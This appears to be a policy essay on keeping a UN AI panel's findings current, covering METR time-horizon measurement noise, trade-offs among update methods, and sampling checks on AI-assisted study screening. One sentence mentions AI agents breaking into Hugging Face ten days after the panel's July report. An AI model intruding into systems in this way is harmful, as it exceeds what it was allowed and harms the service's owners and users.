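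On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The UN panel's report came out more than seven weeks later, but the caption of its time-horizon chart omits the notice.

The problem arises because METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails in order to find the 50% point. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, few remain to show where its success rate falls below half, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

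The effect was already visible in February, when METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimates by one method that correcting for them would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% cut.

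Faster reporting cannot solve this. A panel that published every day in the summer of 2026 would have reduced $T$ almost to zero and still had no reliable value for the strongest model. It could have reported that the best horizon was beyond the range of the test, or it could have used the 80% horizon instead. That was still only 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR has many more tasks of around that length.

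METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November, 196 days after the notice, which is long enough for one doubling at the slow rate and more than two at the fastest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Measurement is still difficult. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A synthesis-only panel can't write harder tests, but it can tell governments and funders which existing tests have become too easy to measure the newest models.

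### What each method gains and loses

A panel has several ways to keep its findings current, and most of them give up some checking:

| Method | Speed gained | Checking lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thematic briefs | Weeks instead of months, on one subject | Outside reviewers have little time |
| Scheduled updates | Quarterly issues cut the average age from 14 months to 9.5 | Either review becomes lighter or the workload grows |
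| Fixed indicators | Evidence can be weeks old | Nobody may ask whether the measure still works |
| Event triggers | The panel responds when something important happens | First accounts are incomplete and often come from the company involved |
| Trends with ranges | None, but the reader can correct for the delay | Very little |
| Forecasts | They cover the months until the next report | Nobody can check them until later |
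| AI-assisted screening | Perhaps a few weeks | The tool may reject relevant studies |

Trends with ranges give readers the most information for the least effort. If the panel prints the last measured value, its date and a doubling time of four to seven months, a reader can work out 14 months later that the true value is probably between four and 11 times higher. A reader who picks the geometric middle of that range, about 6.7, will be wrong by a factor of 1.7 at most, provided the doubling time is between four and seven months. A reader who uses the last value alone will be wrong by a factor of four to 11. The panel's July report gave the range of doubling times but showed the starting value only in the chart.

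The two Anthropic models provide a small test of this method. Starting from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, three months of growth would give between 6.6 and 8.2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The projection was too low, but it was closer than the old value and inside the estimate's confidence interval. One such result can't show whether progress has sped up, so the panel should wait for several before changing the doubling time.

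Fixed indicators, like the yearly ones for the climate, allow fast updates only if somebody keeps measuring them. METR added new models to its page of measurements in February, April and May 2026, but Metavert found on 6 October that the last logged update was from 8 May. METR also warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The September copy of the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement. A panel that republishes such figures should print beside them the date of the last measurement and the names of the missing models.

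How current a yearly review stays depends on the timing of its scheduled updates as well as their number. The Safety Report's two Key Updates in late 2025 split the year between full editions into gaps of roughly 8.5, 1.5 and 2 months, so the latest issue was about 3.3 months old on average. Spacing the same updates evenly would have cut that to two months.

Briefs can also cover slow-moving subjects. In July the UN panel planned briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Evidence on most of these changes slowly, so a brief would mainly give the panel room for detail. The subject of its first brief was not on the list. The agents broke into Hugging Face ten days after the July report came out, so the report could not have covered the break-in whatever its cut-off date.

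A panel could prepare for such cases by deciding in advance what will trigger an update. Serious incidents and notices that an important test has stopped working are obvious choices. New records are too frequent to be a good trigger, so a new result could prompt an update only if its whole confidence interval lies above the range the panel had published. Claude Opus 4.6 would not have met that condition, since its interval began at about five hours. This rule avoids false alarms but will sometimes make the panel slow to notice a real acceleration.

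Forecasts are the least certain of these methods, as shown when experts overestimated novices' success in the laboratory. METR was careful in presenting its forecast in its study of Anthropic. It saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, but added that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. A yearly panel can compare last year's forecasts with what happened and publish the result, so that after a few years governments would know how far to trust the forecasts.

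### Screening studies with AI

The UN panel said that AI can save roughly 60% of the work of screening studies in some settings, but it gave no error rates. The saving means little without them, because a tool that rejected every study would save all of the work. The panel needs to know how many relevant studies the tool wrongly rejects.

The body could check a sample to estimate how many relevant studies the tool wrongly rejects. Suppose a search returns 11,000 records, as in the update of the review on nerve pain, and the tool rejects 6,600 of them. Staff then read 300 of the rejected records, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant. By a standard rule (three divided by the sample size), they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected records, or 66 studies, are relevant. To bring that limit down to ten, they would have to read about 2,000 rejected records without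 finding a relevant one. The share of records they avoid reading would then fall from 60% to about 42%, which is still a worthwhile saving.

It also matters which studies the tool misses. Missing ten at random out of several hundred will rarely change a finding. But a tool that works badly in some languages, or doesn't recognise terms newer than its training data, could remove much of the evidence from poorer countries or about the latest models. Staff could check for this by sampling each language and each recent month separately.

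Using AI to screen papers would make a yearly report only slightly more current. If it cut the panel's own work from two months to one, the growth factor for anything that doubles every four months would fall only from 11.3 to 9.5. AI screening would be more useful between reports, for the regular searches that a living review needs.

AI is less suited to the later steps. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking whether a paper describes a randomised trial is fairly well defined, but deciding whether a trial of last year's models still applies to this year's takes the kind of judgement the models lacked.
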